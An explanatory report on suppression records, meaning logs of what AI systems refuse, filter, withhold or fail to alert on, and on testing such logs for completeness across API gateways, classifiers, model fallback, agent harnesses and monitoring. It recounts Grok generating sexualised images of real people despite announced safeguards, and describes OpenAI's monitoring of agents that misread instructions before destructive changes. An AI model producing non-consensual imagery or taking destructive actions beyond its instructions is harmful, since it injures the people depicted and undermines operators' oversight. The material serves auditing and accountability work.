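# Suppression records: logging what an AI system declined or withheld, and testing whether the log is complete

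## What a suppression record is and why auditors need one

A suppression record is a log of what an AI system did not deliver. Each entry describes one decision to withhold an output, alert or action that someone had requested or the system had already prepared. It gives the time, the stage of processing at which the system stopped, and the reason. The organisation that runs the system, its operator, normally writes the log, but a regulator, court, external auditor or customer with a complaint may later need to rely on it, and they are often outside that organisation. Most of the difficulties with suppression records arise because, unlike most software logs, they list things that did not happen.

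The most familiar kind of withheld decision is the refusal, in which a user asks a chatbot for an image or a set of instructions and the model replies that it will not help. In *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a draft specification for logging refusals, Kamimura (2026) defines a refusal event as an AI system's decision to decline a request for content, and acknowledges that the scheme covers only the refusals that a system logs. A filter block comes from a separate program that stops the request before it reaches the model or discards the finished answer. In an abstention, the system receives a question it is allowed to answer but returns no verdict because its confidence is too low, as when an image classifier passes a scan to a radiologist without a label. In a suppressed alert, software that watches for fraud or intrusion scores an event as suspicious but drops the warning,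 perhaps because the score falls just under a threshold. An action is held back when an AI agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools, drafts a payment or an email and either the agent or a control around it stops the step before it takes effect.

These kinds of suppression differ in how much the affected people can notice. Someone whose request a chatbot refuses sees the refusal. When a fraud monitor drops an alert, neither the customer nor the analyst who would have read it knows. A later review depends more on the log when people outside the system can see less.

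### Four properties of a record

A reader can doubt a suppression record in four ways, and resolving one doubt does little to resolve the others. Financial auditors already have terms for two of them, occurrence and completeness. IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the standard on how auditors identify the risk that a company's accounts contain a misstatement. Singapore adopted it as ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021). In that text, occurrence means that the recorded transactions and events took place and pertain to the company. Completeness means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded".

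In a suppression record, occurrence means that the system did withhold what an entry describes. Operators can have a motive to invent refusals, since a long list of blocked requests makes a company look better when it is under criticism for harmful outputs. Subtler distortions are also possible. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues on how record-keeping for accountability affects organisations. Most respondents who had noticed a change called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified entries.

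Completeness means that every event of the stated kind and period is in the record. The words "should have been" in the auditors' definition presuppose a rule about what belongs in the books. An operator who counts only the model's own refusals and leaves out filter blocks can have a complete record of a small part of the withholding. Two other items on the auditors' list matter for the same reason: classification, which is whether an event was recorded in the proper account, and cutoff, which is whether it was recorded in the right period. A refusal that the software files as a technical error is in the log but missing from the refusal count.

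To test occurrence, auditors start from an entry in the books and look for evidence that the event took place. They can't test completeness this way, because an omitted event has no entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual method, in which auditors start from independent sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace from them into the books. A company's customers and bank, for example, have records of its sales. The paper points out that an agent's log has no such counterpart by default, because the agent writes it and nothing else records each action. The problem is worse for withheld actions, since a mail server may log an email that an agent sends but never receives one that the agent decides not to send.

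Accountants face a similar problem. ISCA gives the example of a telecommunications company, whose revenue an auditor typically cannot verify by examining transactions alone, because call and data activity does not exist in an observable form. The auditor instead tests the systems that capture the start and end of each call and pass them to billing. Similarly, if an AI system's refusal leaves nothing observable, the auditor has to get evidence by testing the mechanism that was supposed to record it.

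When people in software call a log trustworthy, they usually mean that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the system wrote them. This property is called integrity. Engineers protect it with digital signatures and with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data that change if the data change. These methods protect the entries that exist, but Zhao proves, under an explicit set of assumptions, that they cannot establish that the party writing the log left nothing out.

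The fourth property, sufficiency, is whether an entry contains enough information for someone to review the decision. An entry with only a timestamp and the words "policy violation" may be true, unaltered and part of a complete log, yet give a reviewer no basis for assessing the decision. Brandes's stricter definition requires that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites be able to explain why the decision came out as it did, limit what anyone may conclude from it, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes also requires the record to be true, which overlaps with occurrence. The definition does not require the decision to have been right, which is an advantage because reviewers most need good records of bad decisions.

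Whether a record is sufficient also depends on when it was written. Brandes borrows this idea from administrative law. Courts in the United States judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treat reasons supplied afterwards with suspicion. A refusal log that an operator fills in after a complaint might be accurate, but no reader could tell it from a rationalisation.

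Brandes tested how well one large public collection meets this standard. The EU's Transparency Database holds the statements of reasons that online platforms submit when they restrict a user's content or account. Brandes turns the four uses into ten questions that a record must answer. The database's format covers four of them fully, two partly and four not at all. One of the four it omits is how to challenge the decision, though the law requires platforms to give the affected user information on redress, so the user may hold a fuller notice than the public sees. Brandes then read 25 real statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule that the platform applied, and on a stricter reading the figure was 24. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, but no human coded the statements independently, so the figures are indicative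 at best. They suggest that a legal duty to give reasons can produce entries that meet the formal requirements but explain little.

Brandes's work also shows the limits of automatic checking. A schema validator, which tests whether a record has the required fields, accepted a synthetic record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and challenge route were all empty. A false record passed every check Brandes devised. Software can confirm that an entry is correctly formatted, but a human has to judge whether it explains anything, and only evidence from outside the record can show that it is true.

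### Two opposite errors and the missing denominator

An AI system that withholds things can make two kinds of error. It can withhold something it should have delivered, as when a nurse asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid one and the chatbot declines, or it can deliver something it should have withheld. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a stricter filter catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. An auditor who measures only one kind of error can therefore see an improvement where the system has only traded one for the other.

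The arithmetic of the two errors explains why a list of refusals is not enough. Every request falls into one of four cells.

| | Delivery was the right decision | Withholding was the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| **System withheld** | A | B |
| **System delivered** | C | D |

The rate of wrongful withholding is A / (A + C), the share of legitimate requests that the system refused. The rate of wrongful delivery is D / (B + D), the share of requests deserving a refusal that the system answered. A suppression record covers only the top row. Reviewers who read every entry can sort A from B and calculate what share of the refusals were mistakes. That figure is useful, but it is neither of the two error rates, each of which also requires a number from the bottom row. To estimate C and D, an auditor judges a sample of the delivered answers and scales up the result, which requires knowing the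 total number of requests.

Suppose a log holds 100 refusals, and reviewers judge 40 of them mistaken. A sample of delivered answers suggests that 1% should have been withheld. If users sent 5,000 requests, the system delivered 4,900 answers, about 49 of them wrongly. It therefore withheld 40 of the 4,891 answers it should have delivered (0.8%) and delivered 49 of the 109 it should have withheld (45%). If users sent 50,000 requests, the same log and the same 1% give rates of 0.08% and 89%. An auditor can't tell from the refusal log alone whether the system misses 45% or 89% of the requests it should refuse.

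Even when an auditor knows the total number of requests, an incomplete log can give the wrong refusal rates. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a system refuses one group of users more often than another. Each group sends 5,000 requests, and the system refuses 100 (2%) from the first group and 200 (4%) from the second. But the log is missing 120 of the second group's refusals, perhaps because those users write in a different language and the filter for that language runs on a server whose entries never reach the main log. The auditor finds 100 refusals (2%) for the first group and 80 (1.6%) for the second, so the system appears to refuse the second group slightly less often when it actually refuses them twice as often.

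Every entry that remains in this log can be true, unaltered and well explained, satisfying occurrence, integrity and sufficiency, and the auditor will still conclude the reverse of the truth. This happens because all 120 missing entries come from the second group, whose apparent rate drops below the first group's once more than 100 of its refusals are missing. If the losses had been proportional, with 40 from the first group and 80 from the second, the auditor would have computed rates of 1.2% and 2.4%. Both are too low, but the second is still twice the first. An operator's assurance that a log is 60% complete (here, 180 of 300 refusals) is therefore of little use to an auditor without some account of which entries are missing.

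The auditor in this example can notice the gap if the operator also counts deliveries. The second group sent 5,000 requests and received 4,800 answers, and the log contains 80 refusals, so 120 requests have no known outcome. A log that registers each request on arrival, before the system decides anything, is meant to expose this kind of gap. If those 120 requests are also missing from the total, the auditor computes 80 refusals in 4,880 requests, still about 1.6%, and the counts add up.

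### The Grok image case

In a case from January 2026, a chatbot had delivered images it should have withheld, and outsiders could establish little about the company's safeguards. The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, and in late 2025 and early 2026 users could ask it to alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt. Many asked it to undress the people in the photographs.

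Researchers could count the images Grok produced. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics studied images using 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, dated between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. Another analysis, reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, found as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a single day in late December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate in putting the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. These figures rest on different methods and definitions, so they can't be combined into a single total.

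The company's statements suggested otherwise. X's safety account declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, The Media Leader reported. Musk claimed that Grok would refuse to produce illegal content and appeared to blame "adversarial hacking" for the sexualised images, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing*. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* quotes X's mid-January announcement that it had "implemented technological measures" against the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing. The most candid statement, which admitted "lapses in safeguards", was generated by Grok itself, according to Parkin (2026) in *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom*. But a chatbot's text about its own safeguards is poor evidence of what its engineers had found.

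*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused requests for nude images but complied with requests to put the person in a photograph into revealing clothes. Some safeguard was therefore operating, but many people found where it drew the line indefensible. Accounts differ on where that line moved in January. Crowell & Moring describe a ban that applied to all users, but only in jurisdictions where such images are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked altered images of real people worldwide and applied the jurisdictional limit only to newly generated ones.

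Journalists could test the new measures only by sending requests. Nine reporters prompted Grok after the announcement, and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that it still generated sexualised images of people, even after warnings that the subjects did not consent. It also edited photographs that the reporters had said showed abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted that the public account on X no longer produced such images in the same volume. A reporter at The Verge uploaded pictures of himself, and the Grok app, the chatbot interface on X and the standalone website all returned them with clothing removed; Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still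 undresses men* adds that X's promise concerned "the Grok account". On a literal reading, images from the app and the website would not contradict that promise.

Tests like these can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails for ordinary users, because the reporters chose the prompts. The counts of published images reflect real use, but they include only what Grok delivered. An outsider might still find a request on X that got no picture in reply, but a refusal in the app or on the website leaves no public trace. To check the January announcement, an outsider would have needed the number of requests to edit pictures of real people before and after the change, the number that Grok refused, and the rule and country that applied to each refusal. None of the published counts or tests supplied that information. xAI may have kept a log of it, but the public had to take the company's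 word for what the log contained.

Regulators have more power, though it has limits. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later it described the new safeguard cautiously, writing that X "has said" it had implemented measures. By October Ofcom had used its formal powers to gather a large amount of information but had reached no finding. The issues it listed were X's assessment of risk, the ease of reporting illegal content, and X's moderation decisions in response to reports. Ofcom did not mention a count of the requests that Grok refused, and it could not investigate image creation inside the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. In the same update it promised to use its own tests to cross-check a different set of company figures, on how quickly X reviews reports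 of hate and terror content.

In early January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its refusal log, but it can't preserve entries for refusals that the system never logged.

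## Where AI systems withhold outputs, and what each point leaves behind

The user sees a single refusal, but any of several programs may have caused it, and those programs often belong to different companies. Suppose a bank, the operator, has built a security assistant for its staff on a language model hosted by a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The bank's software sends each request to the provider through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. An engineer at the bank asks the assistant to test whether the payroll server is vulnerable to a newly published attack and, if it is, to patch it. The provider's gateway, the classifiers around the model, the model itself, or the bank's own controls on the assistant's actions could stop her request. The suppression record will include the stop only if the program that caused it, or another program that received a signal about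 it, wrote an entry.

### The gateway and the input classifier

The gateway checks who is sending the request and how many requests that customer has sent recently, without assessing the content. If the bank is over its limit, the provider returns an error and the engineer sees a message to try again later. Every web response has a numeric status code, with the 200s indicating success and the 400s and 500s indicating failure. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives 429 as the code for an exceeded rate limit. The gateway can record the event in its access log, but the assistant's own log won't include the request if it begins only when the model starts work.

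A gateway can enforce earlier judgements about content as well as rate limits, which an auditor might leave out of a suppression record because they concern capacity. Operators can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company blocks an identifier after a violation it is confident about. Every later GPT-5 request from that user then returns an error, however harmless. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions of a single user or, where the operator supplies no identifiers, of the whole organisation. An auditor who discards access errors as technical noise will miss every refusal during such a block.

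The input classifier is a separate program that scores the request for risk. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services as well as the engineer's message. A passage in a fetched web page can therefore stop the request, and a log entry that quotes only the engineer's message would then mislead a reviewer about the cause.

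The bank's software determines what she sees. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* says that the API adds no refusal message when it cuts off an answer, so the application has to supply one. If the bank's programmers didn't include one, she gets a blank reply or half a sentence, and may well mistake the refusal for a fault.

Both the provider's classifier system and the bank's software could write an entry at this point. The bank's software can easily fail to write its entry because a refusal can look like a successful response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives with status code 200, the same as an ordinary answer. In a batch of requests submitted together, a refused item even has the result type "succeeded". Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates never detects these refusals, and advises customers to record a separate event for each one. Microsoft's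 cloud service, Azure, returns code 400 when a filter blocks the prompt and 200 when it cuts off the answer. A bank that counted only errors would find the blocked prompts on Azure but miss the cut-off answers, and on Anthropic's API it would miss both.

The invoice can't replace a log either. When a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories where it measures few false positives: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It doesn't charge for a cybersecurity refusal at that point, so an auditor who reconstructed refusals from the bank's bills would miss the engineer's case.

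### The model's own refusal and the output filter

If the classifiers let the request through, the model, which receives the whole conversation and the operator's instructions, may still decline in its own words. The engineer then sees an ordinary reply saying that the assistant can't help with the test. No separate program has made a decision it could log. Unless the API marks the reply as a refusal, someone has to recognise it from the text.

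Refusals are marked inconsistently. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a separate refusal field alongside a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format. In a forum thread, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, developers complained that the field stayed empty when they expected it to mark a refusal, and one objected that the announcement had implied it would work for all calls. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* still presents detectable refusals as a benefit of the fixed-format feature. An operator whose assistant answers in free text should therefore test whether the field marks refusals before using it to count them.

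Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both return the stop reason "refusal", and that a category field identifies the classifier. But the category is empty when a refusal falls under no named policy area, so a reviewer cannot tell from an empty field which component stopped the request. An auditor who counted blank replies as refusals would also overcount, because Anthropic notes that its models sometimes return nothing after a tool has run, when they treat their turn as finished.

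Even an obvious refusal can leave customers unsure of its cause. In April 2026, a customer reported on a Microsoft forum that a model on Azure had begun to answer even "hi" with an apology and a refusal, though nobody had changed the code or the instructions (He, 2026). The customer could not tell from the refusal text whether a content filter was responsible. A moderator explained how to retrieve the request's correlation ID, a reference for tracing a call.

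The output filter checks the answer while the model is producing it or after it has finished. Many applications stream answers, displaying the text as it arrives, so the engineer may already have read several paragraphs of a test procedure when the text stops. In Azure's asynchronous mode, which passes text on while the filter is still checking it, Microsoft guarantees a signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. An entry reading "blocked" would not show that the user had received some of the content, so the entry also has to include how much text had already been sent. OpenAI describes avoiding this problem for some users by delaying the stream until an extra check has finished, so that no text appears if the check fails.

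The reason for a cut-off can also go missing between the provider and the operator's log. In a stream from Anthropic, the stop reason is empty at the start and arrives in a later event. A program that closes the connection early, or saves the text but not that event, keeps a partial answer without the reason it stopped. A stream can also give a misleading reason. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported that answers on Azure broke off under the asynchronous filter but were complete under the default filter. The partial answers had the stop reason "stop", the usual label for a finished answer. This was one customer's report about an older model connected to a search service, and it doesn't prove that the filter removed the text. Even so, a log would record a partial answer with that label as complete.

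### Disclosed fallback to another model

Providers now sometimes replace a refusal with an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic includes penetration testing, which the bank's engineer wants, among its examples of requests that may move from Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps this happens by default, and the user sees a notice and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. If the user turns the feature off, the conversation pauses instead. API customers have to turn the feature on themselves. In these cases the system has withheld the stronger model's answer, but a log of final refusals will omit it because the user got a reply.

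On the API, Anthropic supplies enough information to reconstruct the switch. The response includes the name of the model that answered, a marker showing where one model took over from the other and under which policy category, and a usage list with an entry for every attempt. An operator that stores only some of these fields can still undercount downgraded answers. After a fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model served the conversation and normally sends later requests straight to it. Those later answers have no takeover marker, because no model declined them. If the engineer's first question falls back and she asks nine more within the hour, a count of markers could show one downgraded answer when there were ten. The bank has to check the usage list to find the other nine.

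The refusal count can also be wrong in the opposite direction. If the fallback model has reached its own rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal, so a rise in refusals may come from a capacity shortage rather than a stricter classifier. The response then includes a field with a recommended model for the retry, and an operator that logs this field can separate the two causes. When the bank's software requests a complete answer instead of a stream and a classifier interrupts the first model midway, the API discards the partial text but keeps its length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the usage list.

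Model switches have already made outside evaluation harder. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log event and not in the answer. Evaluators who wanted Fable 5's own results had to search the logs for tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model served each answer. But UK AISI notes that its fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API, and that Inspect ignores it, with a warning, on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The same test can end in an answer on one platform and a refusal on another, so an auditor who compares refusal rates across platforms needs to know the fallback settings.

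A provider can disclose a model substitution in its API logs without notifying the user. Early in 2026, OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* pointed customers to the API request logs, which showed the responding model. The in-product notice appeared only in an early test version of the command-line tool, with other versions to follow within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers had complained about similar rerouting on sensitive topics. An undisclosed substitution looks like an ordinary answer in the operator's log.

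### Events that only the provider can see

Even an operator that stores every field of every response has only part of the record. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a layered defence of refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. Refusals and classifiers can leave a signal in the response, but offline detection happens outside the exchange with the user. On Azure, Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed a pattern of abuse, so the finding may never enter the customer's software logs.

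The API signals in the provider documentation also omit the classifier's score and the threshold that applied. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards, and it does not publish its default fallback routes for each model. The bank can count its refusals, but it can't identify the requests that almost triggered one or check whether another customer would have received an answer to the same request.

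OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread the user's instructions, for instance before a destructive change. The system can alert the customer and stop the conversation, depending on how the customer's software connects. Some connections allow both alerts and automatic stops, others allow only alerts, and OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface allows neither. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the alert can omit the reason. OpenAI warns that alerts "do not provide a complete audit history", so they cannot serve as a suppression record on their own.

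Because the monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, it can also log a stop that came too late. An alert has a field showing whether OpenAI paused the request, but OpenAI specifies that a positive value means only that OpenAI registered the block and does not confirm that execution stopped. If the assistant had already altered the payroll server, a log entry reading "action withheld" would be false. The operator has to compare the alert with its own record of tool calls.

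The providers' signals differ enough that software written for one will miss withheld decisions at another:

| Provider | Event | What the customer's software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier declines a request or cuts off an answer | Status 200 and the stop reason "refusal" |
| Anthropic | A second model answers after a refusal | Status 200, the name of the second model and a list of attempts |
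| OpenAI | A cybersecurity check stops a request | An error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes in the middle of a stream |
| OpenAI | Misalignment monitoring blocks a request before streaming starts | Status 403 and the code "misalignment_policy_violation" |
| OpenAI | A content filter leaves a response incomplete | The reason "content_filter" in the details of the response |
| Microsoft | A filter blocks a prompt | Status 400 |
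| Microsoft | A filter cuts off an answer | Status 200 and the finish reason "content_filter" |

Google's Gemini API reports the two filter events in separate fields, a block reason for the prompt and a finish reason for the answer. In all of these systems, the provider cannot log what the bank's own software stops before sending a request or after receiving a reply. Matching the provider's records to the bank's requires a shared identifier. OpenAI's alerts include the request and response identifiers for this purpose, but an operator that has deleted those identifiers from its own log cannot use them.

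### Tool calls that an agent's harness refuses

Suppose the model agrees to help and proposes a command that scans the payroll server. The model can't run the command itself. It produces a tool call that names the tool and its settings, and the harness either runs the call or refuses it. OpenAI leaves this control to its customers, telling them to check each proposed call against the approved scope, deny unauthorised actions and keep audit logs. The provider can record the proposal, but the reason for the refusal comes from the bank's side. The engineer may see an explanation, or only the result of another step the agent took instead. If the harness saves only the calls it ran, its log won't include the refused one.

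Several components within the harness may be able to refuse. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a control layer that checks an agent's actions before they reach the computer. Jing also ran 94 disguised dangerous commands through the operating-system sandbox, a barrier that limits which files and functions a program can use. The tools or the command shell refused 57, the approval step refused 4, and the agent itself refused 5. An auditor who had only the approval step's log entries would have found 4 of the 66 refusals.

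Components can also have conflicting rules. Jing's policy gate permitted work in a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the current session's folder. The gate could therefore log an action as allowed before the sandbox blocked it. To catch this, the log needs a second entry after the system attempts the action. When a rule in Jing's system requires human approval and nobody responds in time, the system treats the request as denied and attributes the denial to no individual. If an operator logged only the word "denied", the log would not show whether a person had refused the request or nobody had responded.

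An agent also withholds actions when it considers several plans and policy rules out some of them. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares an ordinary log of allowed and rejected proposals with a record that also keeps the options the system considered. The ordinary log answered two of Chernov's six audit questions, and the fuller record answered all six. Chernov designed both the fuller record and the comparison, so the score is weak evidence of the record's practical value. The comparison does identify a gap in logs that begin with the final proposal. If policy ruled out a direct scan and the agent read the server's settings instead, such a log would show only that the agent read the settings.

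### One second of held-back braking

Investigators have used a car's data to reconstruct an action its software withheld before a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 as report HAR-19/03. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path.

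With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, then held back braking for one second. Uber's developers had built in this delay, which they called action suppression, because they were worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded a warning and began to slow down, too late to avoid her.

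An outside observer could not have told whether the car had failed to recognise the danger or had recognised it and waited. The investigators could tell because the car had recorded its detections and planned responses with precise times, and because Uber explained the design of the delay. The data were useful because they included both when the software recognised the need to act and when it acted, and the same reasoning applies to any held-back action. A log of braking commands alone would have shown a late response with no sign of deliberate suppression.

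### Alerts that nobody receives

The engineer's scan may also set off the bank's intrusion monitor, which scores events on the network. If a rule then drops the alert, the analyst on duty doesn't see it. The component that applies the rule is best placed to log the dropped alert, since it has both the score and the reason for dropping it.

Burrow, a commercial monitoring product, keeps a log of this kind. Smikar's *Exporting the Suppression Journal for Audit* describes an entry for every alert that Burrow decides not to email, with the time, user, alert type, severity and reason. For example, the severity may have been below the recipient's minimum, or an AI check may have dismissed the alert as not real. Burrow also withholds an alert if it has emailed one of the same type about the same user within the past hour. An auditor can use the reasons to find the alerts that the AI check alone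 dismissed, which would be impossible with only a count of unsent emails.

One of the reasons, though, covers alerts held back because Burrow had reached a sending limit. The software reconsiders those alerts in its next cycle, so the entry may describe only a delay. The activity feed covers 48 hours. Suppressed alerts stay in a separate history after that, but a customer who wants the complete journal for a longer period has to ask Smikar's support staff for an extract. All of this is the vendor's description of its own product, with no independent test of whether the journal misses anything.

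Even if the journal works as described, its records start at the email step. An alert has to exist before the software can decide not to send it. If the detection rule breaks, there is no alert and no suppression entry, so the journal looks the same as it would if nothing had gone wrong.

Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated faults in the software that reminds doctors of tests and treatments at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert was supposed to prompt thyroid checks for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can harm the thyroid. It stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal identifier in another system, because the alert's rule still used the old one. A second alert, for lead screening in children, stopped when someone accidentally edited its rule. Nobody had decided to withhold either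 alert, so a log of suppressed alerts would not have caught these faults.

The same study covered two faults that produced unwanted alerts. A software upgrade triggered many spurious alerts, and an error in an external drug classification system caused alerts that suggested drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one. Doctors see these wrong alerts and can complain, so the faults are easier to detect than alerts that fail to fire, which Wright and colleagues found particularly difficult to notice.

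They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of such software at hospitals. Of those who responded, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced them at least once a year. The survey was preliminary, and hospitals with problems may have been more willing to answer, which would raise the figures. But respondents could report only faults that someone had discovered, so the survey probably undercounts silent failures even among the hospitals that replied.

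### Entries lost while writing the log

A component can also create a correct entry for a withheld decision and then lose it while saving. Large systems run several processes at once, and these may share one log file. If two processes write at the same moment, one can overwrite the other's line, or the lines can run together so that software can't read either.

Jing measured these losses in the control layer's own log. With two processes writing at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, rising to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The test also produced 12 torn lines. When Jing ran the benchmark one action at a time, the log covered every stage of every action. An operator who checked the software only under light use would have concluded that the log was complete.

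The figures come from one implementation on one Windows computer, in a preprint by a single author, so they are not an estimate for other logs. But losses that increase with the number of writers will cluster in busy periods. They can therefore affect some groups of users more than others and distort an auditor's comparison between those groups, even if nobody intended to hide anything.

Jing's fairly simple repair added a lock so that only one process could write at a time, put each record into a single write, and forced the computer to save it to disk before continuing. The loss fell to zero with one, two, four and eight writers, in five repetitions of each test. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which gives operators of busy systems a reason to leave the protection out.

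The software that reads the log can also hide damage. In Jing's study, it skipped lines it could not interpret, so a search for refusals returned only the intact entries, with no warning about the others. Jing's remedy was a separate health check that counts the malformed lines. This check cannot detect an entry that another process has completely overwritten, because no malformed line remains.

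## Logging the request before the decision

A lost refusal is hard to notice when nothing else in the log refers to it. One remedy is to log every request twice, once when it arrives and again when the system has dealt with it. An auditor can then search for requests that have the first entry but not the second. Kamimura bases the refusal-events draft on this pairing. Version 04, from October 2026, covers requests to generate content such as text or images. For actions that an agent's controls refuse, Kamimura refers readers to a separate scheme, the refusal digests that Sabey (2026) proposes in *Refusal Transparency*.

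### Four kinds of entry

The AI system logs each arriving request as an ATTEMPT entry. It then logs the outcome as DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced content, or ERROR if there was a technical failure. Every entry must give its type, a unique identifier, the time, and the name of the AI system that wrote it. Each type also has its own fields.

| Entry | Further required fields | Optional fields |
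|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | Hash of the prompt; kind of input, such as text or image | Hashes of attached images or audio; session; pseudonym for the user; model; content policy |
| DENY | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Risk category; risk score from 0 to 1; reason in words; whether a human reviewer took part |
| GENERATE | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Hash of the content |
| ERROR | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Error code; error message |

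A log of refusals should also include GENERATE entries, which record the system's answers. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026), the January version of the draft, explains why. A dishonest operator could keep its answers in a separate log and show auditors only the refusals. If the log must contain an ATTEMPT for every request, each hidden answer leaves an ATTEMPT with no outcome.

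The system must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. If an image service writes to its log only after it has decided, the code that handles refusals has to write the entry. The request then leaves no trace if a programmer forgets that step or a manager doesn't want an embarrassing request on record. A service that writes the ATTEMPT first can't use the result of the safety check to choose what to log. Even if the software crashes during the check, the log already contains an entry that lacks an outcome.

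The log can't prove that the operator recorded each request before deciding on it. Kamimura requires an outcome's timestamp to be no earlier than that of its ATTEMPT, but the same system writes both timestamps. An operator could run a quick check on incoming requests, drop the ones it doesn't want on record, and write ATTEMPT entries with plausible times for the rest.

An honest operator can also break the rule by putting the logging in the wrong place. In the bank example, the provider's gateway could reject requests from a user whom the provider had blocked for an earlier violation. If the component that writes ATTEMPT entries sits behind the gateway, it never receives those requests and can't log them.

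### The completeness invariant

The pairing lets us check that every logged ATTEMPT has exactly one outcome. Kamimura calls this rule the completeness invariant. The formula is |ATTEMPT| = |DENY| + |GENERATE| + |ERROR|, where the vertical bars mean the number of entries of each type.

A log can violate the rule in three ways:

- An ATTEMPT has no outcome. Either the logging was incomplete or the system is still working on the request.
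- An outcome has no ATTEMPT. Either someone fabricated the outcome or the logging failed.
- An ATTEMPT has more than one outcome. The data have lost their integrity, for instance because the software wrote an entry twice.

An auditor has to match the entries by identifier, because the totals can agree by accident. For example, a log might contain 1,000 attempts, 930 answers, 55 refusals and 12 errors. The outcomes add up to 997, so three attempts have no outcome. If a fault then duplicates three of the refusals, the outcomes add up to 1,000 and the formula balances, although those three attempts still have no outcome and three others have two. Kamimura's definition rules this out by requiring that no two outcomes refer to the same ATTEMPT, but a dashboard that compares only totals would not detect the duplicates.

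The January version had a related weakness. It compared the attempts in a period with the outcomes in the same period plus a grace period, to allow for slow decisions. Suppose a service receives a steady 1,000 requests an hour, answers each within seconds, and has a grace period of six minutes. An auditor who applies this formula to one hour finds 1,000 attempts but about 1,100 outcomes, because the longer window also includes the outcomes of the next six minutes' requests. In January Kamimura read a surplus of outcomes as a sign that the system "may have fabricated refusals", so a perfect log could have led to an accusation. The definition in version 04 has no such window.

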